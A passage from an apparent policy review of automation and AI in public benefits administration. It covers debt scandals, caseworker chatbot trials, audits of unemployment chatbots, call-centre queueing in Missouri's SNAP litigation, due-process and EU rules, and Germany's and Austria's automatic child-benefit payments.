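| MiDAS | Fixed data-matching rules | Automatic findings of fraud, with large penalties |
| Dutch childcare benefit | A learning model, and officials' own suspicions | Full repayment for small shortfalls |
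| Smart Check | A learning model | No large-scale harm; the city stopped after a pilot |
| Swedish, French and British models | Statistical risk models | Extra checks, concentrated on some groups |

Neither of the two largest automated failures used AI, if AI means software that learns from examples. Robodebt's central calculation was a division that anyone could have done on paper. A better model would not have helped, because the scheme never estimated how likely a debt was to be real. Automation mattered because it removed the manual work that had limited the number of letters, along with the officials who might have noticed that the sums made no sense.

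The harm traced to machine learning is narrower. The Dutch model concentrated checks on people without Dutch nationality, and officials could not see why it flagged someone. This was serious discrimination, but the law determined the size of the debts. Agencies have mostly used AI to choose whom to check, so this history does not show that it is safe. If agencies let it stop payments or issue debts, its errors would do the kind of damage that simple rules did in Australia and Michigan. Those errors could also be harder to find than those of a wrong formula, which fails in the same way every time.

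In all three scandals, the agency treated a discrepancy as proof and left the claimant to disprove it. An agency can avoid this by confirming a debt with the original payslips before sending a notice, and by continuing to pay during an appeal.

### Does fear of debt keep people from claiming?

Debt notices can also affect people who never receive one. In the earlier formula for claiming, the possibility of a later debt adds a cost on the right-hand side:

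p × b × T > L + C + S + q × D

Here q is a person's estimate of the chance of getting a debt notice, and D is the harm the notice would do. Someone who sees a 10% chance of a A$5,000 debt will subtract A$500 from the value of the claim. People living from payday to payday may fear a sudden bill more than this expected loss suggests. They may also greatly overestimate q, as Americans did with the chance of a tax-credit audit.

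Direct evidence that this keeps eligible people away is limited, and the best comes from the Earned Income Tax Credit. Guyton, Leibel and colleagues (2018), in *Tax Enforcement and Tax Policy*, found that people whose claims the American tax authority audited by post were less likely to claim the credit in later years. Part of this fall was intended, because some of them had never qualified. But many had lost the credit because they did not answer the letter or sent too little proof, so the audits probably also deterred some eligible people.

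That result concerns people who had been through an audit themselves. The only trial evidence in this field on the wider public suggests otherwise, because the no-penalty promise in Bhargava and Manoli's notices did not raise claims. The promise may have failed because a letter does little to reassure people, or because fear was not stopping them from claiming. Neither study covers a scandal on the scale of Robodebt. Researchers could compare later claims by people who received false debts with those of similar people whom the data-matching happened to miss, and then look for the same effect among their relatives and neighbours.

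## Language models that help claimants and caseworkers

Agencies have mostly used automation to check on claimants, but a language model could also do some of the work of claiming benefits. Chen, Esposito and colleagues list five tools in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* that Nava, an American company that builds software for public services, was developing in December 2025. The tools cover most of the tasks where a language model might help.

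| Task | Cost it could lower | Nava's tool and its stage |
|---|---|---|
| Finding benefits and local services | Learning | Referral generator, in pilot |
| Explaining rules | Learning, perhaps psychological | Chatbot, pilot complete |
| Filling in forms | Compliance | Form-filling assistant, in pilot |
| Reading payslips and other documents | Compliance | Document analyser, in pilot |
| Translating | Learning and compliance | Part of the chatbot |
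| Summarising cases | None directly, but it saves staff time | Call-notes summariser, prototype only |

Checking documents may be the most useful of these uses. One SNAP applicant interviewed for *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (Jo, Zhang et al., 2025) sent in a year of income records, waited days for a reply and then had to supply another 24 months' worth. Software that checked the records on arrival could have requested the rest immediately. Translation could also be much better. Rutgers researchers reviewed 56 SNAP websites. Eleven had a chatbot, and only 4 of those chatbots supported Spanish.

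There is still no good evidence that a language model has raised take-up. Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation as Due Process*, found few rigorous American evaluations of how government chatbots affect take-up, errors or staff time. Two randomised trials published since then measured the quality of answers and drafts, but not enrolment.

### Right and wrong suggestions for caseworkers

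The first of these trials, *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026), tested 125 caseworkers at non-profits in Los Angeles, who help people apply for a dozen or more programmes but do not decide claims. Between May and July 2025, they answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's SNAP rules. The questions were based on the kinds of mistakes that federal auditors find in real cases, and two experts checked each answer. In a typical question, caseworkers had to say whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, which depends on the client's age and disability status.

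A control group of 31 worked unaided, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The suggestions were scripted so the researchers could decide how many were wrong, from none to 21 of the 45. The results therefore do not depend on how good any particular model was in 2025.

Unaided caseworkers got 49% of the questions right. Their average accuracy rose to 57% with a chatbot that was 53–73% accurate, to 73% with one that was 80–93% accurate, and to 76% with one that was 96–100% accurate.

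The average conceals a good deal of harm, though. On the 35 questions for which some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, a wrong one lowered accuracy by about 18 percentage points compared with no suggestion at all. The damage was greatest where people needed the least help. These results also make it possible to work out how accurate a chatbot has to be before it does more good than harm. If A₀ is caseworkers' accuracy alone, A₁ their accuracy with a right suggestion and A₂ their accuracy with a wrong one, the chatbot breaks even when it is right in a share

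q = (A₀ − A₂) / (A₁ − A₂)

of cases.

| Questions | Alone | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Break-even chatbot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85% | 30% | about 80% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% | about 55% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% | about 17% |

The 80% figure is rough because it rests on only four easy questions. Still, a chatbot that is right 75% of the time would greatly help caseworkers with obscure rules but would probably make them less accurate on questions they could already answer. An agency therefore needs to know a chatbot's accuracy on routine questions as well as its overall score. When the researchers tested Nava's actual chatbot on the trial's questions, it got 85% right overall and between 76% and 82% right on the sets of 45 that caseworkers had faced.

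These caseworkers mostly could not catch the chatbot's mistakes, although agencies often say that a trained person will. They reported following about 70% of its suggestions, and how closely they followed them did not vary significantly with the chatbot's quality. Their estimates of its accuracy had almost no relation to its actual accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). They also ignored many correct suggestions. When every suggestion was correct, they still got only 65% of the hard questions right, which Gosciak and colleagues put down to a lack of trust.

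Showing the source of an answer might help with both problems. The Los Angeles chatbot already does this, according to Route Fifty's *Los Angeles turns to AI to give public benefits enrollment a boost* (2025). It draws only on approved documents, and the language model does not handle the citations, so a caseworker can compare the summary with the original. Busy staff may not do so, and Gosciak and colleagues are now studying whether citations improve accuracy.

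The trial probably overstates the benefit in an ordinary office, because participants had agreed not to look anything up. They also thought only about half of the questions resembled their daily work. The suggestions did not save time either. The median question took 37 seconds with a chatbot and 38 without.

### From better answers to more enrolments

Nava also ran a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers in six organisations. About 65% of those with access used the chatbot, sending an average of 14 prompts each, and use declined over time. Results were inconclusive on whether it eased the caseworkers' own learning and psychological costs, and they did not cover clients' burdens. The chatbot's answers required a 10th- to 12th-grade reading level, lower than the policy manuals but above the recommended 8th grade.

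An effect on take-up would probably be hard to find at this level of use. Fourteen prompts in 14 weeks is one a week, so a caseworker who sees 20 clients a week uses the chatbot for about one of them. If it raises the chance of a correct answer by 24 percentage points, as the medium-quality chatbot did in the trial, about 1 client in 80 gets a right answer instead of a wrong one. For many of those clients, the mistake would not have kept them from getting the benefit. The effect would be larger with heavier use. Chen and colleagues found "super users" where managers kept encouraging the tool and staff had taken part in training. They also found more activity at sites that handle new clients quickly than at those doing long-term casework.

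The headline figure on Nava's page is a 40% average improvement in accuracy with the chatbot. This appears to be the relative gain from the trial, in which accuracy rose 21 percentage points, from 49% to 70%, across all the chatbots. The figure is for scripted suggestions in a test, and the pilot did not measure whether clients got better advice.

### Auditing the chatbots for unemployed workers

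Claimants who use a chatbot directly have no caseworker to question the answer. Ho and colleagues found unemployment insurance chatbots in 25 states and asked each one three questions in July 2025. Only 14 gave a helpful answer on how to file a claim, eight could list the documents a person needs, and six properly addressed whether someone who quit for health reasons might qualify.

Most of these chatbots were menus of prepared answers with some ability to match typed questions to them. When asked about documents, New Jersey's chatbot displayed a notice that pandemic benefits had ended, which could lead a newly unemployed person to think there was nothing to claim. Georgia had announced that its chatbot identified requests accurately 99% of the time, but it failed the question about documents. New York's chatbot, which had won an innovation award, answered none of the three questions.

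Five states used generative AI, and these systems did much better on the basic questions. On 11 harder questions, Indiana's and Mississippi's systems each got 10 right, Florida's got 9, Michigan's 7 and South Dakota's 3. One question was based on the false assumption that anyone unhappy at work can quit and claim benefits, and none of the five systems accepted it.

They did worst with dates and arithmetic. Florida requires total earnings of at least one and a half times those in the best quarter. A person who earned $7,000 in total and $3,000 in the best quarter needs only $4,500 to qualify on this test, but the chatbot wrongly treated $7,000 as too little. South Dakota's chatbot gave a period for counting past earnings that extended beyond the spell of unemployment. Current models are much better at arithmetic, so the audit shows what states offered claimants in mid-2025, not what is now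 possible. In any case, no state needs a language model for this calculation. A rules engine can compare $7,000 with $4,500 correctly every time, and the language model can be used to collect the two earnings figures and explain the result.

A fair comparison would also count human mistakes. The American tax authority's helpline gave wrong or incomplete answers 38% of the time in 1987. By 2008 its error rate had fallen to 9%, but callers waited longer and more of them never got through. No similar figures exist for unemployment call centres, which usually put their newest staff on the phones and close by late afternoon. A chatbot that is right 85% of the time and available at night may help someone more than an official they cannot reach.

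A chatbot's wrong advice matters most when it tells eligible people that they don't qualify, because they don't apply and nobody discovers the error. People wrongly told that they qualify waste an application, but the agency corrects the mistake. Online eligibility calculators, many of them older than language models, carry the same risk. They reduce a long government form to a few questions, and *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) notes that this convenience may make them less accurate. Nel Escher and Nikola Banovic published a method for auditing such tools in 2020. A calculator that leaves out medical expenses, for example, could wrongly tell a pensioner that she is ineligible when those expenses would bring her under the income limit.

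### What rejected applicants trusted

Jo and colleagues explored whether people would rather ask a machine. They interviewed ten people who had been refused SNAP at least once, and let each one question a chatbot built on Indiana's policy manual and GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model.

Several participants expected to feel less embarrassed using AI. One felt less watched, and another said "you can ask questions all day long and it's not gonna care". This gives some support to the idea that claimants find a language model more like a form than an interview. But others worried about the same indifference. One feared that AI would be more likely to deny people, and another said that a person at least listens. A third once had no lease to prove his housing costs, and a caseworker suggested another kind of proof. Participants could imagine software doing that too, but few had a reason to expect it.

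The chatbot also created some new work. One participant said she would call the SNAP office to double-check its answers, which adds a step to the process it was meant to shorten. She also would not give it her case number, although she regularly emailed details like that to caseworkers. Five of the ten participants accepted its answers without checking, despite explicit warnings that they might be wrong. In the Los Angeles trial, even professionals could not tell good suggestions from bad, so these five may have been taking a larger risk than they knew.

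Ten volunteers from an online forum cannot show how common these attitudes are. Nine of them had a degree, and they rated their own digital skills highly. People who struggle with forms because they read poorly or have no computer might trust a chatbot more or less than these volunteers did, or might never open one.

### Colorado's trial of AI-drafted questions

Software can also help claimants indirectly, by helping officials decide faster. In Colorado, when a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, an adjudicator sends follow-up questions to one or both, and the exchange can take weeks. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) built a tool that suggests topics and drafts the questions. They trained a small open model, Llama-3 8B, on 46,000 past examples. It ran inside the state's own systems because claimants' records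 could not leave them.

Eight adjudicators worked through old claims from people who had quit their jobs, with the tool one week and without it the next, and produced 788 drafts. Reviewers then compared drafts for the same claim without knowing who or what had written them.

All eight adjudicators called the tool useful, but it saved an average of 4 seconds per claim, which was not statistically significant, and reviewers did not prefer the drafts written with its help. Adjudicators using it asked slightly more questions (4.3 versus 3.8), so claimants would have had more to answer. The two adjudicators who said it often helped them spot new topics wrote better drafts with it. Such tools might therefore help weaker staff catch up with their colleagues, though this evidence comes from only two people.

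An agency that only compares results before and after it adopts one of these tools can credit the tool with improvements that have other causes. Reviewers preferred the model's unedited drafts to the questions Colorado had sent out at the time, by 54% to 31%. But they also preferred the questions adjudicators wrote without AI during the trial to the historical versions, by 56% to 26%. The staff taking part may have been better than average, taken more care because they were in a study, or had no backlog. Magesh and colleagues think the tool could still help in a crisis, when agencies hire many beginners. This is plausible, since the model did about as well as experienced people with time to think, but the trial did not test it. The trial also did not test a stronger model, which might need less editing.

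### Announcements and results

Maryland has hired the AI company Anthropic to provide an assistant that will help residents apply for SNAP, Medicaid, cash aid and a nutrition programme for mothers and young children, and help caseworkers verify documents and eligibility. *Building and Governing AI Systems* (Yoo, Watkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that state staff process more than 150,000 documents a month by hand.

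At five minutes each, 150,000 documents a month would take 12,500 hours of work, or the full-time labour of about 80 people. The possible savings are therefore large, but misreading even 2% of the documents would mean 3,000 mistakes a month. The announcement gives the purpose and scale but no results. The most useful results would be the share of applications that fail for a missing document and the number of days people wait for a decision, measured before and after the assistant was introduced and compared between offices that got it early and late.

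Other states are moving in the same direction. New Mexico is among the six that told KFF they were using or planning AI for Medicaid's work rule, including to process documents. A 2026 cross-state assessment by Code for America, which Yoo and colleagues cite, found that AI was already part of document processing, fraud detection and eligibility work. But agencies' use of these tools doesn't show whether claimants are better off. One state agency claimed that its system had taught itself all the eligibility rules and eliminated a massive backlog within a month, but a system can also clear a backlog by refusing people quickly.

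In late 2023 the Behavioural Insights Team, which began as a unit of the British government, found in an experiment that people using a chatbot took slightly longer to find information, but that the task felt easier and their trust in AI grew. The longer search times suggest that the chatbot did not reduce compliance costs, while the greater ease suggests a small reduction in psychological costs. The increase in trust is welcome only if the chatbot is trustworthy.

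Federal rules also limit how American agencies can use language models. For unemployment insurance, only civil servants may advise claimants on eligibility in their specific circumstances, and Ho and colleagues think Indiana's chatbot has broken this rule. SNAP also requires civil servants to conduct interviews. An FNS study of simpler automation found that the software could prepare a case for an official but not decide it, so officials had as many tasks as before, even if each took less time.

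### An agent on the claimant's side

These limits do not apply to software that acts for the claimant. A personal AI agent could in principle search for benefits, collect payslips from email, fill in the form and answer the agency's letters. It could do much of what the Pennsylvania helpers did, at any hour. Nava's form-filling assistant, which gathers data from several sources, is a step towards this, although it is for caseworkers.

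Access would be unequal at first. To use an agent, people need a device, a connection, digital records and a willingness to share their passwords. Those who won't give a chatbot their case number are unlikely to give it their bank login. Libraries or food banks could run agents for people who have none, and one of Jo's participants said that some people would feel more comfortable with a tool from a local food bank than with one from the government.

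A false statement on a claim could cost the claimant money. Suppose a form asks for gross monthly pay, which is $2,000, but an agent enters the take-home pay of $1,700. If the benefit falls by 30 cents for each dollar earned, the claimant is overpaid $90 a month and owes $1,080 after a year. The agency will pursue the claimant, who signed the form, and a system like Michigan's would have treated the mismatch as fraud. If a popular agent misread the same question for everyone, thousands of claims would contain the same error and might look like an organised scam.

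Claimants have little protection if the bad advice comes from the government's chatbot. In *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981) the US Supreme Court refused to hold the government to an official's mistake about eligibility, and Ho and colleagues expect courts to treat chatbots the same way. A private company may be more likely to be held liable. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation after its chatbot misinformed a customer. It is unclear whether that reasoning would apply to the maker of an agent that fills in benefit forms. The simplest safeguard is for the agent to show each figure next to the document it came from before the person signs.

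Agencies would also have to cope with more claims. If an office takes t minutes over each application and its own software cuts this to t′, its total workload still rises whenever

new applications / old applications > t / t′

An office that gets 10,000 applications a month and spends 45 minutes on each needs 7,500 staff hours a month. If AI cuts the time to 35 minutes but claimants' AI agents raise the number of applications to 15,000, the office needs 8,750. Many of the extra applicants would be entitled people who used to give up, the group this help is meant to reach, but all applicants would wait longer. The effort of applying would also no longer discourage people with weak claims.

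When anyone can use a language model to write a fluent, detailed account of why they cannot work, officials learn less from reading one. They may then rely more on evidence the claimant cannot write, such as payroll data, bank records and doctors' notes sent directly by the surgery. That would suit people with one employer and a regular doctor. A cleaner paid in cash by six households has no such records, and officials would give less weight to her own account of her hours.

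## Correcting wrong decisions: phone queues, appeals and legal duties

An official who disbelieves the cleaner and refuses her claim may be wrong, and the harm depends largely on how hard the mistake is to correct. Suppose two agencies each pay 1,000 people $300 a month. The fast agency wrongly stops paying 50 of them, but a phone call restores the money within three days. The slow agency wrongly stops paying only 10. Two of them win their benefit back after four months, and the other eight give up and lose a year's payments.

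missing payments = people wrongly stopped × monthly benefit × months without it

The total is $1,500 at the fast agency (50 × 300 × 0.1) and $31,200 at the slow one (2 × 300 × 4 + 8 × 300 × 12). The slow agency does about 20 times the damage with a fifth as many mistakes, but it could truthfully report higher accuracy (99%, compared with 95% at the fast agency).

### From the letter to the back-payment

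American states must normally send a letter at least ten days before cutting someone's SNAP food assistance. KFF Health News' *New Work Requirement Adds Red Tape to Missouri’s Snarled Food Aid System* describes Kelly Thweatt, a 64-year-old Missourian who got such a letter and could not understand it, because her income had not changed. Someone in her position has to call the agency to find out what to dispute.

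Suppose the call reveals that a claimant's payslip is missing. She sends it, then waits for an official to link it to her case. If the official still says no, she can ask for a hearing before someone who did not make the original decision. Federal SNAP rules give her 90 days to ask and the state 60 days to decide. If she wins, the state pays what it owes her, usually going back no more than a year.

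People who ask for a hearing before a cut takes effect can usually keep the benefit in the meantime, though they may have to repay it if they lose. This protection ends when their current period of eligibility runs out, so it does little for people who fail a renewal, and it doesn't help new applicants, who have no benefit to keep. Both groups must wait without the money, and if they are evicted during that time, being paid two months later does not reverse the eviction.

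### How many people appeal

Most people never reach a hearing. In a review of private insurers that run Medicaid for the states, the US health department's inspector general found that patients or their doctors appealed only 11% of refusals to approve treatment in 2019. The insurers reversed 36% of the decisions appealed, so appeals changed about 4% of all refusals (0.11 × 0.36). These patients already had Medicaid, and people refused Medicaid itself may behave differently.

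People claiming cash benefits also appeal rarely but often win when they do. In Britain, claimants have appealed fewer than one in ten decisions on Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, since 2013, but have won about two-thirds of recent hearings. American judges approve roughly half of the disability claims that reach them.

People with strong cases are more likely to persist, and many bring new evidence, so these success rates do not mean that half or two-thirds of all refusals are wrong. A low appeal rate does not prove that decisions are good either. If an agency wrongly refuses 1,000 people, 10% of them appeal and 65% of those win, appeals correct 65 mistakes and leave 935. In a 1973 work cited by Daw and colleagues, the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw argued that burdensome appeals reveal only a small fraction of an agency's errors. He wanted agencies to monitor the accuracy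 and speed of the whole system instead of relying on claimants to complain.

### When ten callers an hour get no answer

A claimant usually has to get through on the phone long before a hearing. Suppose 100 people an hour ring a benefits office and each call takes 12 minutes. Answering every call would fully occupy 20 staff. An office with 18 staff can answer only 90 calls an hour. If the other ten people ring again in the next hour, the office will get 110 calls and still be able to answer only 90.

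callers still unanswered after n hours = 10 × n

In the ninth hour, 180 people are trying to get through and half of them fail, although the office is only 10% short of staff. A manager looking at the call log might conclude that demand has almost doubled, even though no more than 100 new people have called in any hour.

Even 20 staff would not be enough in practice, because calls come in bursts and an office with no spare capacity cannot catch up after a burst. But fairly small changes can stop the backlog from growing. Eighteen staff could handle 100 calls if each took 10.8 minutes instead of 12. A chatbot as the first point of contact would also help, but if it dealt with 20 simple calls of six minutes each, it would remove a fifth of the calls and only a tenth of the work.

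Daw and colleagues modelled this process for SNAP, which requires an interview that most Missouri applicants do by phone. The usual staffing formula, Erlang-A, which federal guidance mentions, treats callers who hang up as gone for good. On that assumption, hanging up relieves the queue. But people who need food assistance have no other supplier, so many ring again within hours or days. Others have to ring back about a missing document, and those who succeed return at their next renewal. When a call centre is overloaded, the model implies that

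people lost per day = new applicants − (successful interviews − renewals)

Daw and colleagues use the number of people who stop trying as a rough minimum for procedural denials. Suppose a centre has 600 new applicants and completes 600 successful interviews a day. If half the interviews are renewals, 300 new applicants get through and 300 give up. If people had to renew half as often, renewals would settle at a third of the interviews, and 200 new applicants would give up.

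The data came from daily reports on four Missouri call centres between September 2021 and December 2023, which the state disclosed in a lawsuit. At three of the four, callers gave up on more than half of their calls. One centre, with 52 staff and calls averaging 22 minutes, received about 2,930 calls a day, more than twice as many as it could answer. In the model, only about 620 of those calls come from new applicants, and the rest are repeat calls and renewals. Getting the average wait at this centre below a minute would take 125 staff according to Erlang-A and 194 according to the new model.

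The reports do not identify repeat callers, so Daw and colleagues had to assume how many callers retry and how soon. Their comparisons between remedies are therefore more reliable than their staff numbers. Missouri had estimated that it needed at least 150 more staff to get waits below two minutes. In the model, 50 more would be enough if calls took half as long. With no extra staff, the state would have to shorten calls by 75% or let people renew once a year instead of every six months.

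An official can hardly establish a family's income and expenses in under six minutes, so the 75% cut looks unrealistic. Yearly renewal is more attractive, but a federal appeal ruling in the same lawsuit, *Holmes v. Bax* (Eighth Circuit, 2026), describes Missouri's renewals as typically annual already. If so, the state would gain much less from this change than the model suggests.

### Mary Holmes and the Missouri call centre

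Mary Holmes rang Missouri's social services department three times in January 2022 to ask for a SNAP application, and nobody answered. She paid a relative to drive her to an office, where staff took her application but would not interview her that day. Over the next month she rang at least eleven times, often holding for more than two hours. In February the state denied her application because she had not been interviewed.

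*Holmes v. Knodell* (2024), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri, describes how software led to refusals when there were too few staff. The eligibility system automatically refused any application without an interview after 30 days, however often the applicant had tried to get one. When the queue was too long, the phone system played a message and hung up. An automatic dialler rang most applicants once, and if someone pressed 2 to say they had no time to talk, it never rang them again. Callers could book an appointment only after getting into the queue. In July 2023 the system turned away 64,053 calls to the interview line, which the state by then labelled "redirected" instead of "deflected", and more than half of all refusals were for missed interviews.

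Missouri let applicants phone for an interview at a time that suited them, an approach that works only if someone answers the calls. In a Los Angeles trial that Daw and colleagues cite, doing this raised approvals by 6%.

The judge ruled that Missouri had broken SNAP law, disability law and the constitutional guarantee of due process. During the case, the plaintiffs' lawyers gave the state the names of just over three dozen people who could not get interviews, and the state promptly arranged interviews for them. A lawyer could evidently get a client past the queue, but this did not help the thousands of callers without one.

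In May 2025 the judge ordered the state to answer 90% of callers within 20 minutes and to keep rejections for missed interviews to 20% of applications. The average wait that March had been just under 50 minutes, according to *Federal court orders Missouri to take action to improve SNAP* by NCLEJ, the legal centre that represents the plaintiffs. NCLEJ's *Federal changes delay long-overdue overhaul of Missouri’s troubled safety net systems* reports that later monthly data suggested fewer disconnected calls and fewer rejections for a missed interview alone. But Holmes lost her benefits again during the lawsuit, this time because the state said she had filled in her renewal form incorrectly.

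In August 2026 the Eighth Circuit upheld part of the 2024 decision, reversed part of it, cancelled the order and sent the case back. It held that the SNAP provisions on timely, accurate and fair service do not give individuals a right they can enforce in court. At the April hearing, one judge had suggested a narrower order, with penalties if Missouri disobeyed, according to Courthouse News Service's *Missouri resists SNAP reforms at Eighth Circuit*. An order limited to the plaintiffs could guarantee them an interview without shortening the wait for anyone else.

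Since October 2026, Missouri has asked for proof such as bills, receipts and leases in cases where it used to accept a person's own statement. In late November, Cunningham (2026) reported in *More Missourians need SNAP benefits* that approvals were falling while need was rising. Advocates suspect that the paperwork is reducing approvals, though the tougher work rule could also be responsible. In the queueing model, extra document requests make things worse for everyone by causing more repeat calls and fewer successful interviews.

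### Can an official catch the software's mistakes?

Having a person make the final decision may not be much of a safeguard, since caseworkers in the Los Angeles trial mostly missed the chatbot's mistakes. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in 100. This could mean that the software was nearly always right or that the clerks were hardly checking.

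Evidence from child protection is more encouraging. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault had given some families the wrong risk score. Staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

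The Allegheny staff had details of the allegation and, unlike the caseworkers in Los Angeles, could look up records, so they had other information to compare with the score. A reviewer of benefit claims will probably catch more mistakes if she can see the payslip or phone the claimant. She also needs enough time, and an official reviewing 100 flagged cases in an eight-hour day has less than five minutes for each.

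Nowak proposes a stricter rule for humanitarian aid, under which software may put people in a queue for human review but may never reject anyone. Missouri's automatic refusals on day 30 would break this rule. The rule offers less protection when money is short. If the budget covers 300 families, the family the software ranks 900th will get nothing unless the reviewer moves it up, even though nobody has formally refused it.

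### The duty to explain

American courts treat benefits that people are entitled to as a form of property, which the state cannot take away without fair procedure. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that New York had to give people notice of its reasons and a hearing before it stopped their welfare payments. Someone wrongly cut off might otherwise have nothing to live on while they appealed.

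The court took a less demanding view of disability insurance in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), partly because that benefit does not depend on financial need. It allowed the government to stop payments first and hold the full hearing afterwards. Judges now weigh what the person stands to lose, how many mistakes an extra safeguard would prevent, and what it would cost the government. Put roughly, a safeguard is due when

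loss from a mistake × mistakes prevented > cost of the safeguard

If a clear letter explaining each decision costs $2, explaining 1,000 decisions costs $2,000. Preventing a single wrongful loss of $3,600 would more than pay for that. Courts do not literally do this calculation, but it shows why a clear letter is easy to justify.

Federal courts applied this duty to a formula in Idaho, where the state calculated a yearly Medicaid budget for the home care of each adult with developmental disabilities. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2012), the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho would not approve a letter in which the state said that a person's budget came from an inventory of their needs but did not explain why the budget had gone down. In a later decision, the same court noted that the lack of explanation had left people unable to challenge the cuts effectively. The Ninth Circuit upheld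 a ban on reducing budgets without adequate notice in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015).

Idaho had refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret, according to ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans*. The group, which represented about 4,000 people in the case, says the ban restored about $30 million of Medicaid help a year. The state later considered a different assessment tool, whose publisher did not let Medicaid recipients see the manual. ACLU of Idaho (2023) reported that a judge ruled that withholding the manual throughout the process, including appeals, was incompatible with due process.

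These rulings matter for AI because an agency can disclose its model without explaining its decision. A claimant can dispute a statement such as "we counted two hours of help with washing, not four", but she can do little with a risk score of 62 or a file of thousands of model weights. A rules engine can list the facts and rules behind each result. An agency that uses a learned model may have to work out the reasons separately before it can write an adequate letter.

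The duty to give proper notice can be hard to enforce after a benefit has stopped. In *Filyaw v. Corsi* (2025), the Eighth Circuit rejected a federal claim by a woman who said that Nebraska had ended her Medicaid without proper notice. Her claim failed because the faulty notice was in the past, she was not at risk of another like it, and she had been able to ask for a hearing.

### European rules and their delay

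Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Governments can still authorise automated benefit decisions in a law that contains suitable safeguards. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as a solely automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning might cover a fraud score that officials almost always follow.

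The EU's AI Act goes further. As Nowak notes, it classes AI systems as high-risk when they are used by public authorities, or on their behalf, to assess eligibility for essential benefits. It requires effective human oversight of these systems and warns against relying too readily on their output.

These requirements were due to apply from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, citing delays in preparing technical standards and national supervision. Systems already in use before that date are covered only if their design changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An agency that installs a system in November 2027 and leaves it largely unchanged could run it for more than two and a half years before the requirements apply.

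The same regulation makes it easier for agencies to check for discrimination. It gives organisations that use high-risk systems, not just those that develop them, limited permission to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Amsterdam's experience suggests this could be useful, since leaving nationality out of a model there did not make it fair.

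### People who never receive a decision

The AI Act does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people. It probably would not have covered Robodebt's averaging or the Dutch authority's all-or-nothing repayment rule. A phone queue can also exclude thousands of eligible people without any AI. Daw and colleagues point out that no uniform federal standard limits how long a SNAP applicant may spend on hold.

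All these rights apply only after a decision, or at least an application. Someone who hears that the wait is two hours, hangs up and never applies has no decision to appeal and no case for an official to review. The same is true of someone who has never heard of the benefit, or whom a chatbot wrongly told not to apply. An agency could find some of these people by comparing wage and tax records with its list of recipients, but neither the GDPR nor the AI Act requires it to do so.

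## Automatic and universal payments

Some agencies search their records for people entitled to support, and a few pay them without waiting for a claim. Other governments pay everyone, which avoids most of the paperwork because nobody has to prove they are poor. Both approaches spare people much of the work of claiming, but the agency still has to know who they are, where they live and how to pay them.

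### Paying someone who has not claimed

Germany pays child benefit of €259 a month per child, which parents currently have to claim. *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung eines antragslosen Kindergeldes* (Bundesregierung, 2026), a government bill, sets out how officials could pay many families without a claim.

| Step | What happens | Who may still need a form |
|---|---|---|
| Link records | The federal tax office gives each newborn a tax number and sends the family's details to the benefits office | Families who arrive from abroad |
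| Establish entitlement | The benefits office checks that the child lives in Germany and that a parent works there | Families for whom another EU country may be responsible |
| Find a bank account | The office uses the account it already pays for an older child, or one that the parents have registered with the tax office | First-time parents with no registered account |
| Pay | The office chooses which parent gets the money, and the family can change this for the future | Families whose records leave any doubt |
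| Correct later | The tax office reports when the child or parent moves away | |

Software will mostly decide which families go through this process. The other families will get a letter with a code that opens a pre-filled form, as parents of newborns have since 2024. The government expects about 40% of claims to become unnecessary, saving 40 minutes each. It rejected automatic payment for every birth because it could not count on recovering money paid by mistake.

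Germany's parliament passed a bill in July 2026 to pay child benefit without an application (Bundestag, *Gesetz zur Einführung eines antragslosen Kindergeldes*, 2026). The government planned to start with second and later children in March 2027 and add first children that November, according to a plain-language guide from the Bundestag. Another document before the Bundestag lists people the scheme leaves out, including orphans, foster children and separated parents.

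If records allow an agency to pay a share m of entitled people automatically, and a share t of the others apply successfully,

take-up = m + (1 − m) × t

If 80% of eligible people are enrolled automatically, take-up is 94% when 70% of the rest apply, but only 83% when 16% do. Automatic enrolment therefore still needs a good application process for the people it misses.

### Measured effects in Europe and Canada

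Austria has paid family allowance for newborns without an application since 2015. The Austrian Federal Ministry of Finance's *Automatic Family Allowances without Application* estimates that this saves about 80,000 families a total of 39,000 hours a year, or roughly half an hour each. The effect on take-up was probably small, since few parents miss out on child benefits even when they have to apply. In Belgium, The Brussels Times' *Thousands of families do not claim benefits to which they are entitled* reported that 5,000 to 11,000 entitled children were not receiving them, less than half a percent of those under 18. Although child benefits are among the easiest payments to automate, automation can raise their take-up less than that of other payments because they have the least non-take-up.

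Automatic payment could raise take-up more for means-tested benefits than for universal ones. The table compares people who had to apply with people who did not, for two schemes where both groups can be measured.

| Scheme | Application needed | Automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Flemish school allowance (means-tested cash) | 28.0% of all pupils received it in 2018–19 | 40.8% received it in 2019–20 |
| French energy voucher (means-tested help with bills) | About 16% of expected new recipients used one in 2024 | 82% of automatic recipients used one in 2024 |

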